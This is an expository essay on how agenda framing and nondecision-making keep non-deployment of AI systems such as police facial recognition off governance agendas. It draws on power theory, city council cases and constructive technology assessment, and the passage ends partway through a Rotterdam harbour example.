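# How agenda framing removes non-deployment from AI governance debates

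## What does it mean for non-deployment to be off the agenda?

Non-deployment is a decision not to put a technology, or one use of it, into service, either temporarily or permanently. Much of the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) deals instead with who audits a system, who gives notice of it, and who monitors it while it runs. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind in organisations, points out that such measures presuppose a system in operation. A debate can skip the separate question of whether the system should run at all, without anyone having argued against non-deployment. Political scientists explain this with the idea of an agenda, the set of questions and options that a decision-making body treats as open. Framing, which means describing an issue so that some aspects, causes and remedies stand out more than others, helps determine what gets onto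 the agenda.

An invented example shows how much can depend on which options are listed. A nine-member city council is considering giving its police facial recognition software, which matches a face in an image against a database of known faces. Option A is to deploy the software with an audit, option B is to deploy it with an audit and public notice, and option C is not to deploy it. The members rank the options as follows.

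| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | C | B | A |
| Two | B | A | C |
| Two | A | B | C |

Suppose the chair puts only A and B to the vote. The five members who want no facial recognition prefer B to A, as do the two whose favourite is B, so B wins by seven votes to two. If the chair also puts C to a vote against B, C wins by five votes to four.

No one changed their mind between the two counts. The seven-to-two vote looks like consent, and a newspaper could fairly report it as broad agreement on deployment with safeguards, but five of those seven members would have preferred no deployment. The vote could not have revealed this because non-deployment was not an option. The result would also have been seven to two if all nine members had ranked non-deployment last.

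The chair could not have got B by changing the order of the votes. C beats both A and B by five to four, so it wins in any order that includes it. Order matters more when majority preferences form a cycle, with one majority preferring X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a paper on the theory of voting, credits Richard McKelvey with showing in 1976 that an agenda setter can then reach any outcome she likes by arranging the proposals. Later work found that she has less power when voters look ahead, since a majority must still approve whatever passes. In the paper's own model, she controls the agenda in real time and regains much of her power when the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. The invented council's problem is not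 manipulable, because no majority prefers anything on the list to C. A chair who wants B has to keep C off the list or add a fourth option, such as facial recognition only for missing children, that wins over one of the five.

Leaving C off the list works only when the council cannot get the same result by rejecting every option on it. If the final question is whether to adopt B, and a "no" leaves the city without facial recognition, the five vote "no" and get what they wanted. But the council may have agreed beforehand to choose between A and B, or the police may already have the software. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes a February 2026 hearing at which members of the city's Fire and Police Commission learned that officers had kept using facial recognition while a policy to limit its use was still in draft. Rejecting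 the draft would have left the police with the software and no rules.

### Chosen, rejected or never put

Governing bodies sometimes choose non-deployment. In 2019, Oakland's city council banned city use of facial recognition, though the city's police had not yet obtained any (ABC7 News, *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech*).

Sometimes a body considers non-deployment and rejects it. In June 2026 a majority of San Diego's council voted to keep, rather than cancel, a contract with the company Flock Safety for automated licence plate readers, cameras that log passing cars. Five months later the council voted unanimously to end the programme, as the public broadcaster KPBS reported in *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Unlike in the invented council, members changed their minds. One withdrew his support in October because residents feared that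 immigration agents were using the cameras. Another followed in November, after news that the police had allegedly used them to track one of their own officers and a civilian.

Sometimes nobody raises the option at all, as when the invented chair offers only A and B. The claim that framing removes non-deployment from AI debates applies only to this case, not to councils that considered refusal and rejected it, however poor their reasons.

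Cameras go up whether a council rejects the option of not deploying them or is never offered it, but the two cases leave different records. A rejection leaves a failed motion, or a stated reason that others can dispute, whereas an omission leaves a vote about something else. A missing motion does not prove that framing kept the option out. Officials may have considered it in private and dropped it, or perhaps nobody on the council wanted it, in which case a vote would have changed the minutes but not the result. Anyone who alleges exclusion needs some evidence that the option had supporters and that the procedure gave them no chance to ask for it.

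### From a ban on one use to a ban on development

The narrowest form of non-deployment is a ban on one use. Oakland's police asked the city council to ban only real-time facial recognition, such as scanning a live camera feed for wanted suspects. They wanted to keep searching a mugshot database run by a nearby county. The council passed the wider ban instead.

A local ban covers more uses, but its reach is limited. San Francisco's May 2019 ban on facial recognition applied to the police and other city departments. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that it did not apply to businesses, private individuals, or federal agencies at airports and ports.

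A moratorium halts a technology for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Milwaukee's police chief announced what was in effect a moratorium less than a day after the February hearing. He banned everyone in the department from using facial recognition, and his chief of staff said the department would keep working on its policy and not use the software until the policy was finished.

A ban on a class of systems is wider still, because it applies no matter who runs them or where. An example would be a law against all software that infers people's emotions from their faces or voices. A ban on development goes furthest, because it forbids building systems as well as running them. An example would be a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Organisations can also choose not to build. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi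 and Singh, 2026) calls an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system non-development, and distinguishes it from abandonment, which is stopping the building or use of a system after work has begun. By that definition, San Diego abandoned its cameras, but Oakland did not, because it never had any.

The order from narrow to broad is only rough, since a moratorium may cover a whole technology for a month and a ban on one use may last forever. More importantly, one form of non-deployment can be open for debate while another is closed. San Francisco could consider refusing its own use, while companies went on developing facial analysis, as Fortune (2019) noted. Milwaukee's halt ends when the department completes a policy for using the software, so its terms lead back to use, although the department also dropped its efforts to acquire permanent access.

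In the text archived by ETO AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, the first article of the European Union's AI Act lists prohibitions of certain AI practices among the Act's contents. One of the Act's stated purposes in the same article is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Some of the prohibitions are red lines, meaning they rule out a use in advance without weighing its benefits. But a proposal that Europe should adopt less AI overall would run against the Act's stated aim. So knowing that policymakers discussed a ban tells us little about whether non-deployment was on the agenda unless we know what the ban covered.

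### Development, deployment and use

Development covers everything from gathering data and training a model to building the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines deployment as the process of making the finished system available for its intended use. Use is what people then do with it. When one company sells a face-matching program to one police force, these steps happen in order and someone can refuse at each. The company can decline to build the program, the force can decline to buy it, and a detective can decline to run a search.

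European law divides the sequence differently. The first recital of the AI Act, in the text of the Council of the EU (2024), lists development, placing on the market, putting into service and use separately. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, in the wording current before an amendment of July 2026, define a "deployer" as the body that uses a system under its own authority, such as the police force, rather than the company that supplies it. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. Temporary testing in real-world conditions counts as neither placing on the market nor putting into service if the tester meets the Act's conditions. People could therefore encounter a system in the street before it had legally been put into service.

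A general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, blurs the steps much further. A council can debate the one intended purpose of a face-matching program, but no single decision to deploy covers everything done by a model that writes letters, summarises complaints and sorts applications. Suppose a city licenses office software and the vendor adds such a model in an update. Staff first use it to summarise letters and later to rank benefit claims. The developer regards the ranking as the city's choice, the city regards the model as part of software it bought years ago, and nobody has ever discussed at a meeting whether software should rank benefit claims.

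The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also deploy models internally, for their own work, and that outsiders know little about those systems. A company can thus withhold a model from the public while its staff use it every day. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so refusing to deploy one is fully effective only before its release.

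AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, also blur the life-cycle stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that the standard stages suit systems with fairly distinct phases of development, validation and deployment. Tests before deployment predict agents' behaviour poorly. The companion report on agents keeps the stages anyway, so that its principles fit existing rules and standards. Its sequence starts at design and development, so its guidance begins after the decision to build.

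Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given purpose, tend to begin even later. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), many safety cases about AI alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) either refer only to deployment or treat development in limited detail. Non-deployment is still possible under this method, because a developer that takes a safety case seriously will hold the system back if the case fails. But non-development is no longer an option, because the system already exists by then.

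### What the public discusses and what an institution takes up

At the Milwaukee hearing, a resident who heads a local technology organisation told the commissioners that "guardrails do not fix the core problem". Large numbers of people had consistently spoken against adoption at public meetings since the previous year. The commission could do little because the state legislature had worked to remove its authority over police policy. Meanwhile, officials elsewhere were drafting rules on how to use the software.

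*The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) supplies the terms for that gap. The systemic agenda is the general range of controversies that people regard as legitimate public concerns. An institutional agenda is a narrower "set of concrete items scheduled for active and serious consideration" by a particular body, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. In Milwaukee, going without facial recognition was on the systemic agenda, but the item being prepared for the institutional agenda was a policy for using it. Later scholars have kept the two apart. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) reviews research on the public's agenda and on the policymakers' agenda as separate programmes that would gain from more contact.

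According to Cobb and Elder, institutional agendas always lag behind the systemic one, and the lag widens in times of war, depression or technological change. This is partly because decision makers have limited time and give older items, those left unresolved or due for periodic revision, priority over new ones. Decision makers also guard the formal agenda, so an issue needs the support of at least some of them to get on it. The article bases its argument on examples and earlier scholarship. Its account of the lag is a hypothesis, and it does not measure the lag.

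San Diego illustrates both mechanisms, though they worked in favour of refusal there. A city ordinance requires a yearly review at which the council may renegotiate, alter or cancel its surveillance programmes, so cancellation is one of the older, recurring items on the agenda. The review was due in December 2026, but the council president moved it forward to 16 November after the allegations against the police became public. A decision that the schedule would have delayed by weeks came within days.

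Non-deployment can be off the agenda for firms even while researchers propose it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of work on AI safety for young people, collects proposals to delay deploying systems until independent auditors have examined them and to consider alternatives that don't use AI. It adds that companies do not commonly treat non-deployment as a legitimate safety measure.

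Non-deployment can therefore be off the agenda to different degrees. It may be missing only from the formal list while people outside the chamber demand it, as letters, lawsuits and crowded hearings will show. Or it may also be missing from public discussion, because nobody thinks a city or a company could sensibly propose refusal. Cobb and Elder give an older American parallel. For decades, many people thought it improper for the federal government to aid schools, which kept the merits of such aid from being seriously considered. Political scientists call it a nondecision when a demand is suppressed before it reaches formal decision. The weaker the demand, the harder it is to tell a nondecision from lack of interest.

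## How can power work by keeping a question from being asked?

The simplest way to find out who has power is to look at who wins. In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that writers who saw a ruling elite in American life had never checked the idea against actual decisions. *Power* (Lukes, 2005), first published in 1974, covers the argument that followed and describes the test Dahl proposed. The researcher has to define the suspected elite, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which it wanted something different from other groups, and show that it regularly got its way.

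Dahl went on to study decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that passed, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had made a proposal that others rejected. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city, which scholars call the pluralist view. Wolfinger (1971) defends the pluralists in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, and notes that Dahl counted 231 "Social Notables" and 238 "Economic Notables" in New Haven, with only 24 people in both groups.

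Dahl needed open disagreement because he defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The researcher knows what B would otherwise have done when the two openly want different things, but has to guess when B says nothing.

The method therefore covers only decisions a body made and options somebody proposed. If a researcher applied it to the invented council's vote between two kinds of deployment, they would record a seven-to-two success for deployment with notice and no defeat for the five members who wanted no facial recognition.

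### The second face of power

Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a few people held the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that each group's approach and assumptions determined its conclusion in advance. Dahl had described one face of power, which is winning open contests. The article added that people also exercise power when they strengthen values and practices that limit public debate to issues that cannot hurt them. Stone (2006) later called the article a third way between the elitist and pluralist camps.

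The next year, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named this second face nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act. A council that votes down a ban or votes to postpone the matter has made a decision. In a nondecision, the grievance never becomes a question that anyone has to answer.

The explanation rests on an idea that another political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider, put forward in 1960 and called the "mobilization of bias". He meant that every way of organising politics encourages some conflicts and stifles others. No institution can avoid this, because it needs procedures and any procedure makes some disputes easier to pursue than others. If a council takes its agenda items from department heads and gives each member of the public two minutes to comment, a request to buy software will reach a vote more easily than a request to do without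 it, even if nobody designed the procedure with software in mind. Lukes quotes the definition that Bachrach and Baratz later settled on, which describes the mobilization of bias as a set of values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that consistently benefits some groups at the expense of others. They did not assume that the winners are always a small elite, and gave the example of the Vietnam War, whose opponents faced a bias that favoured a clear majority.

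### Ways to stop a demand

The 1963 article lists four things that can keep a grievance from becoming an issue: force, power relations among groups, dominant values, and the accepted rules of the game.

Bachrach and Baratz use "force" to mean removing the target's choice. If police arrest a protest's organisers on the morning of a council hearing, the organisers can't attend, whether or not they have changed their minds. People often resort to force after a threat has failed, and it can backfire. When the Nazis killed civilian hostages to pacify occupied countries, resistance stiffened.

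A threat leaves the target with a choice. It works only if the target understands what is wanted, regards the penalty as a loss, minds that loss more than giving up the demand, and believes the threat is serious. Black protesters who sat in at segregated businesses in the American South knew they might be hurt, but went anyway because they cared more about their cause. Threats are easier to research than most other methods because someone who dropped a demand out of fear can later explain why.

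Co-optation gives people making a demand a place inside the institution, or part of what they want, in the hope that they will stop pressing for the rest. Lukes describes how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders responded this way to the demands of Black residents. They made certain appointments, set up task forces on poverty and backed some welfare measures, which kept the demands from becoming politically dangerous. Black residents gained access to the city's politics through open struggle, including riots.

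An appeal to existing norms can stop a demand without anyone having to refuse it. Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study by the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a small town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts.

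People who control the rules can also change them, for example by raising the number of votes a proposal needs or by moving a subject to another body. David Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power* explains that a tax bill in the United States Senate may in practice need 60 of 100 votes, because opponents can otherwise block it by prolonging debate. Senators who know this may not bother to propose one. In Milwaukee, the state legislature's efforts to strip the Fire and Police Commission of authority over police policy had a similar effect on residents who wanted no facial recognition, although that does not prove that the legislature was targeting them.

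Opponents can also block demands at different stages. In their 1970 book, as Lukes quotes it, Bachrach and Baratz list demands that opponents stifle before anyone voices them, keep hidden, stop before they reach the deciding body, or defeat while officials are carrying out the policy. The last item stretches the term "nondecision-making", because if a council passes a ban and the police ignore it, the council still made a formal decision.

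In their 1997 book on "agenda denial", Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross ranked the tactics opponents use to keep a demand off the agenda by the resources they require. Ignoring the demand, denying that there is a problem, or refusing to recognise the group making the demand takes almost none. Attacking the group's credibility takes more, as does placating it with a committee or a symbolic gesture. Lawsuits, economic threats and violence take the most, so opponents usually try tactics that require less first. A researcher who looks only for threats will therefore miss most agenda denial. The most common form, doing nothing, is also the hardest to tell from ordinary inattention.

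### U.S. Steel's silence in Gary, Indiana

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study a nondecision in the field. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had taken so long to make dirty air a political issue. According to Lukes, he first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities.

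He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did so only in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city.

Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel had delayed the air pollution issue while hardly entering local politics. For a long time nobody raised the subject, because people anticipated how the company might react. Its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to deter them. When activists began to press for an ordinance, they could not get the company to take a position. Executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and do nothing. "If only there had been a fight, then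 something might have been accomplished!" one activist recalled. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and even then the company influenced the ordinance's content without openly intervening.

Gary and East Chicago differed in two ways, so the delay could have come from the dominant company, the strong party or both. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and was less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about dirty air. A strong party organisation also held the issue back, except where industry had a reputation for power. There, a strong party made the issue more likely to surface. Crenson thought parties preferred benefits that they could hand to particular supporters, whereas clean air goes to everyone.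 The costs of controlling pollution fall on a few firms, which have a strong reason to resist.

He also found that issues compete. People tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern. This counts against the pluralist idea that issues rise and fall independently, and suggests that a question can drop off the agenda because another has replaced it.

The weak point is the assumption that Gary's residents would have acted sooner if U.S. Steel had been less dominant. Lukes considers this very plausible, because people would rather not be poisoned and a similar population in East Chicago did act sooner under different conditions. But he adds the proviso that pollution control did not mean unemployment. In a city that depended on one company, people could reasonably have feared that it would. If they did, some of the silence in Gary may have reflected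 residents' own judgement about jobs.

### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz require a grievance to identify power. If a researcher finds no conflict, open or hidden, they presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes objects that this rules out manufactured agreement by definition. He argues that power has a third dimension, which shapes what people want so that they never develop a grievance. They may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural and unchangeable, or because they believe God ordained it.

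The danger is that an observer who dislikes what people want can always say that someone made them want it. Lukes accepts that the burden of proof is on the researcher, who must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have wanted or done something else, and must identify the mechanism that prevented it.

For the first task, Lukes suggests watching what people do when control loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. He also considers the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often taken for a genuine consensus. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of that system, converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality and offered a way out. These conversions suggest that they had not simply accepted their rank, though Lukes concedes that such evidence can never be conclusive.

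He also limits the claim to cases where the powerful could have known the consequences of their conduct. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without checking its effects is exercising power over its customers, because it could have found out. Cigarette companies were not exercising that kind of power before anybody suspected smoking was harmful.

In the second edition Lukes admits mistakes in the first. He had said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He now treats power as a capacity, which its holder may never need to use and may use for other people's good. He also concedes that he had treated people's interests as all of one kind, when people have several kinds that conflict. This applies to Gary, where a steelworker had an interest in both clean air and a pay cheque.

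People may also stay silent for other reasons. Lukes reproduces a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why subordinate groups do not rebel, only some of which involve anyone shaping their desires. They may be resisting in secret. They may be getting something in return, or pursuing other things they value, such as esteem, within the system that exploits them. Resistance may require more than they have.

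In a modern example, Hubert writes that many middle-class and poor Americans oppose taxing very large estates because wealthy interests have encouraged the false belief that the tax might fall on them. The factual mistake is evidence of influence, but a person could know exactly who pays and still think the tax unfair. A survey could separate these explanations by telling people who would pay and then asking them again. It would be much harder to do the same for a belief that no alternative exists, since a researcher cannot correct it by supplying a number.

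### Attention and framing

Communication researchers use "agenda" too, usually for the issues that occupy the public rather than the items before a council. In the founding study, published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues these voters considered most important with the issues the news media covered most. The two rankings matched almost exactly. The study was small and could not show by itself whether the coverage shaped the voters' priorities or reflected them. It dealt with which issues people pay attention to.

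Robert Entman's influential 1993 article on framing concerns what people see in an issue once they are looking at it. He argues that a frame favours a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. When a newspaper describes facial recognition as inaccurate because of poor training data, the natural remedy is better software. Switching the system off becomes an obvious remedy when the newspaper describes it as a way of following people through a city.

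A city can talk about facial recognition constantly and rarely hear anyone suggest refusing to use it, because coverage raises attention while the accuracy frame narrows the remedies people consider. Reporters may adopt that frame because a study of error rates has just come out, without anyone having suppressed a demand, so the narrowing alone is not a nondecision. The frame matters to the study of power when someone proposes refusal and officials dismiss the proposal as beside the point, on the grounds that everyone knows the issue is accuracy.

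### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Pluralists thought the idea was bad science. Lukes quotes the political scientist Nelson Polsby, who pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen. Someone has to choose which of them matter, and Polsby thought it plainly inappropriate for an outside observer to pick outcomes that the residents themselves did not care about. Richard Merelman, who labeled Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" in 1968, and other critics attacked the idea of anticipated reactions. They argued that if someone stays silent because they expect retaliation, nothing has happened that a researcher can verify.

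Wolfinger argued that the concept rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and would not support sensible conclusions about power even with the data researchers can collect. He also argued that to say power explains why people did nothing, a researcher needs a theory of what they would have done if left alone. If they don't act as the theory predicts, either someone has exercised power or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which.

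Wolfinger was especially scathing about the 1970 book, which defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. He remarks that, on this definition, the decision-maker commits a nondecision "every time he wins". The book's own examples give him some support. It says that Baltimore's leading business association made a nondecision when it warmly supported racial integration, because this helped to keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided and so weakened the militants further. If both opposing and supporting a demand can be nondecisions, no behaviour could count as evidence that a nondecision did not occur.

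Anticipating others' reactions can also restrain the powerful. Wolfinger notes that in Seattle, most of the businessmen whom one researcher had identified as the city's power structure favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have weakened trade unions. They were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. Bachrach and Baratz left out a similar case from Springdale. A local club could get changes from the village board by gathering enough support, because board members feared that the club would otherwise run candidates against them.

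The replies to these objections vary in strength. Bachrach and Baratz had already answered the objection that nondecisions are invisible. They wrote that a researcher cannot see a nondecision but can see the grievance and the values and procedures working against it, and so can study the process. Vidich and Bensman had done this in Springdale. Lukes adds that difficulty in proving an exercise of power is no reason to conclude that none occurred. This is correct, but it is not evidence that power was exercised. Crenson's design is a better answer to Wolfinger, because comparing a city with a similar one that lacks the suspected cause gives the researcher a way to tell whether power was exercised or the theory is wrong.

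Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, raised a different objection. He argued that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish nondecisions that come from covert control from those that come from a general mobilization of bias. A chair who quietly removes an item from the agenda exercises covert control. A rule that all items must arrive three weeks ahead also keeps some demands out, but it may exclude items from the chair's friends as often as those from her opponents. The 1970 definition requires a nondecision to protect the decision-maker's interests, but Debnam points out that a general bias need not do so.

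Bachrach and Baratz answered in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). They wrote that in a fairly stable political system, power belongs mainly to those who shape its norms, precedents, institutions and procedures, rather than to those who make decisions or even set agendas. The pluralists took these things as given, but a student of power should ask who built and maintains them. This is a good reason to investigate the three-week rule, but it does not settle whether the rule excluded a particular demand by design or by accident, which was Debnam's complaint.

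### A four-part test

The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Polsby accepted that an outcome counts if a significant number of people in the community wanted it and did not get it, and he thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting such outcomes when people openly pursued them. Bachrach and Baratz came to require a grievance that an investigator can observe. It is fair to ask anyone who claims a nondecision has taken place for four things.

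There must be an *identifiable demand*, meaning that some person or group wanted the missing option and left evidence of it, such as a letter, a comment at a meeting or a statement to an interviewer. The demand need not have reached the formal agenda, since a nondecision works by keeping it off. This requirement deals with Polsby's objection that there are infinitely many non-events. But it excludes the cases that interest Lukes most, in which people never form the wish at all.

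A claim that a question was kept off the agenda should identify the step that stopped it. Someone may have struck the item, narrowed the terms of reference, moved the subject to another body, made a threat or invoked a rule. A rule that applies to everyone can count, but then the claim should be that the procedure was biased. A claim that an official covertly excluded the demand needs evidence of what the official did.

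Bachrach and Baratz define bias by who benefits, so anyone claiming bias has to name who gained. Gaining from an outcome gives someone a motive, but it is weak evidence by itself because almost any outcome benefits somebody. The accused may also have shared in the loss. An accused official, for example, might have welcomed a ban.

Calling a defeat a nondecision requires evidence that the demand was not rejected on its merits. Otherwise, every lost argument would count as one. If the body heard the proposal and rejected it for reasons about the proposal, such as its cost or its effect on crime, that was a decision, however bad the reasons were. If officials said only that the subject was outside their remit or that the time for raising it had passed, they did not reject it on its merits. A further check is to look at a comparable body that did hear the demand, or at a later hearing in the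 same place.

The Springdale school administrators meet the first requirement, because researchers learned what they wanted. They fail the second, because no one took a step against them, and the case is better described as bias in the town's customs. Gary comes closer after the activists organised. They had a demand, U.S. Steel gained from the delay, and East Chicago had already adopted a similar ordinance. But they were stopped by the company's refusal to take a position, which counts as a step against them only if Crenson is right that officials held back because of it. The test does not cover the years before anyone in Gary complained, although by Crenson's account the company's reputation kept the issue from coming up at all in those years.

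## Does involving the public in design replace "whether" with "how"?

The four-part test identifies demands that never got a hearing. An institution can also hear people on a different question from the one they came to raise. If a city invites residents to help design its facial recognition system, a resident who wants no system may spend three evenings discussing how long the police should keep the footage. She can speak, but her main objection is not on the agenda.

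Constructive technology assessment (CTA), developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, brings affected groups into the design of a technology while developers are still working on it. Its founders wanted to give those groups more influence, earlier in the process. Critics argue that people gain a say in how to build a technology but lose the chance to ask whether to build it.

### Promotion on one track, regulation on the other

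Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, argue that societies divide the handling of technology between people who promote it and people who control it. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the historian of technology Johan Schot writes that designers in laboratories get plenty of room to tinker without thinking about effects, in case such thoughts hamper their creativity. Regulators then limit how people may use the finished product, but do not steer the research behind it. Schot gives pollution as an example of how this fails, because chimney filters and catalytic converters did not solve a problem that, in his view, called for using far less energy and material.

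Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects, joined the regulatory track. Experts did it at first, and later versions also consulted the public. Schot (2001) objects in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* that both kinds judge options that have already been designed. His example from industry is the car "clinic", where manufacturers invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration. Drivers then seem to want only more of these, because nobody has asked them about their travel problems. The founders of CTA were thus also objecting to a narrow list of options, the same flaw that made the invented council's seven-to-two vote misleading.

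### Collingridge's dilemma

Consulting people late matters because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time they are clear, the economy and daily life depend on the technology, and it is very hard to change. *The Luddites' Veto*, the libertarian magazine Reason's attack on Collingridge's followers, recounts his main example, a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

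Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, explains in *Towards Innovation Democracy?* (2014) that technologies become entrenched partly because people and firms are reluctant to write off the effort they put into learning a new way of doing things. Firms also adopt what they expect others to adopt. Nineteenth-century typewriter makers chose the QWERTY layout to stop the type bars jamming, and it is still used on touchscreens, which have no type bars.

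Collingridge counted refusal among the early choices. He wrote that it was still possible to restrict microelectronics, "even to the point of deciding to do without it altogether". His dilemma therefore applies as much to deciding whether to have a technology as to deciding how to design it. Refusing is easiest early on, when there is the least evidence to support it. Stirling suggests a partial way out: examining the purposes and interests behind an innovation, since these are usually much clearer at the start than its effects.

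CTA answers the dilemma by having people look ahead throughout design and use, and by keeping the design changeable. Schot cites a waste disposal site designed so that engineers could reduce its risks later, which gave them and the groups concerned time to negotiate what a safe site would be.

### Strategies and criteria

Schot and Rip identify three general strategies. In *technology forcing*, a government or another body sets a demand that existing products cannot meet, such as a very strict emission limit, and leaves developers to work out how to meet it. *Strategic niche management* gives a new technology a protected space, such as a trial of electric cars in one town, where developers and users can learn from it before it competes in the open market. *Loci for alignment* are places, such as a standing forum, where developers, users and regulators can adjust their plans to each other.

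The strategies differ in how they allow a technology to be refused. A firm that cannot meet the emission limit cannot sell its product, and a town can end a trial that goes badly. A forum has no comparable way to stop a technology, so opponents have to persuade the people who came to develop it.

Schot judges a CTA process by three criteria. *Anticipation* means that participants look for social effects early and keep looking, because some effects will be unexpected. *Reflexivity* means that they recognise the assumptions about users and society that every design contains, including their own. *Social learning* has two levels. At the first level, developers get better at meeting existing wishes, as telephone companies did when they noticed that customers liked to chat. At the second, participants question the wishes and requirements themselves.

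All three criteria concern the quality of the process. Schot sets no goal in advance, such as less pollution or more privacy, and leaves the participants to decide what is desirable. A process could therefore meet every criterion and end with the developers dropping the product, or without anybody suggesting that they drop it.

### Where an objection goes

According to Schot, once CTA is normal practice, people will treat resistance to "specific social aspects" of a technology as a sign that the design needs more work, not as technophobia. His encyclopedia entry calls such resistance "an opportunity to optimize the design". This is an improvement for critics whom developers used to dismiss, and it suits a resident who complains that face-matching software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It does not help the Milwaukee resident who said that guardrails do not fix the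 core problem, because Schot addresses objections to particular aspects and does not say what should happen to an objection to the whole technology. The entry adds that CTA is not meant to make technology play a less dominant role in society, only to change the form that control takes.

Schot reports that Jaap Jelsma and Brian Wynne, who studied technological controversies, found that attempts to resolve them often restrict discussion of alternatives that don't use the technology. He regards this as a departure from CTA's principles. So the founders' idea of a good process allows for doing without the technology, although none of the three criteria requires anyone to raise that option.

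Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, criticise technology assessment more broadly. They use the philosopher Armin Grunwald's distinction between acceptance, which is whether people will put up with a technology, and acceptability, which is whether they ought to. Acceptance is a factual question that a survey can answer, while acceptability is a question of value. They argue that assessors often neglect acceptability because value judgements seem subjective and assessment institutes have promised to be neutral. They also mention that discussion in some CTA workshops was mostly about start-up firms and regulation. In exercises with lay people, participants did discuss whether the technology was desirable, but the organisers rarely turned those discussions into plans for action.

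Lucivero and colleagues review other people's work and do not count cases, so their "often" is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. In their account, people in the lay exercises were free to ask whether they wanted the technology, and the question was lost later, between the discussion and the decision.

Who takes part also matters. Organised groups can send a representative to a workshop, but people who belong to no group may have no one to speak for them. Participants also differ in how well they argue, and someone who builds prototypes for a living will usually sound more convincing about what is feasible than someone who dislikes the idea.

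### Meat substitutes and a harbour

Two of the Dutch cases that Schot evaluates show how the two questions can be separated. In the 1990s, a government programme on sustainable technology used CTA to plan new protein foods. Several ministries and the companies Gist Brocades and Unilever supported the project, which was meant to find out whether developers could create appealing foods that could displace meat. Representatives of firms, supermarkets, universities, consumers and environmental groups met three times. They made the developers pay more attention to taste and texture, and several firms and universities started new research programmes.

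Schot calls the project highly successful in this sense, but notes that the participants never discussed food values and that second-order learning never occurred. Across most of the wider programme, managers felt pressure to produce promising technologies, because businesses were the only source of lasting funds. That pressure could plausibly remove the question of whether to develop a product without anyone opposing it, since a workshop that recommended no product would have left its sponsors with nothing to develop.

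The other case began in April 1996, when the Dutch cabinet set aside a year for public debate about expanding Rotterdam's harbour. The government had recently pushed through an unpopular freight railway and wanted to repair its reputation. It set up an organisation called VERM to determine, with the public, whether new infrastructure was necessary. Schot treats the process as CTA in practice, though nobody had labelled it that.

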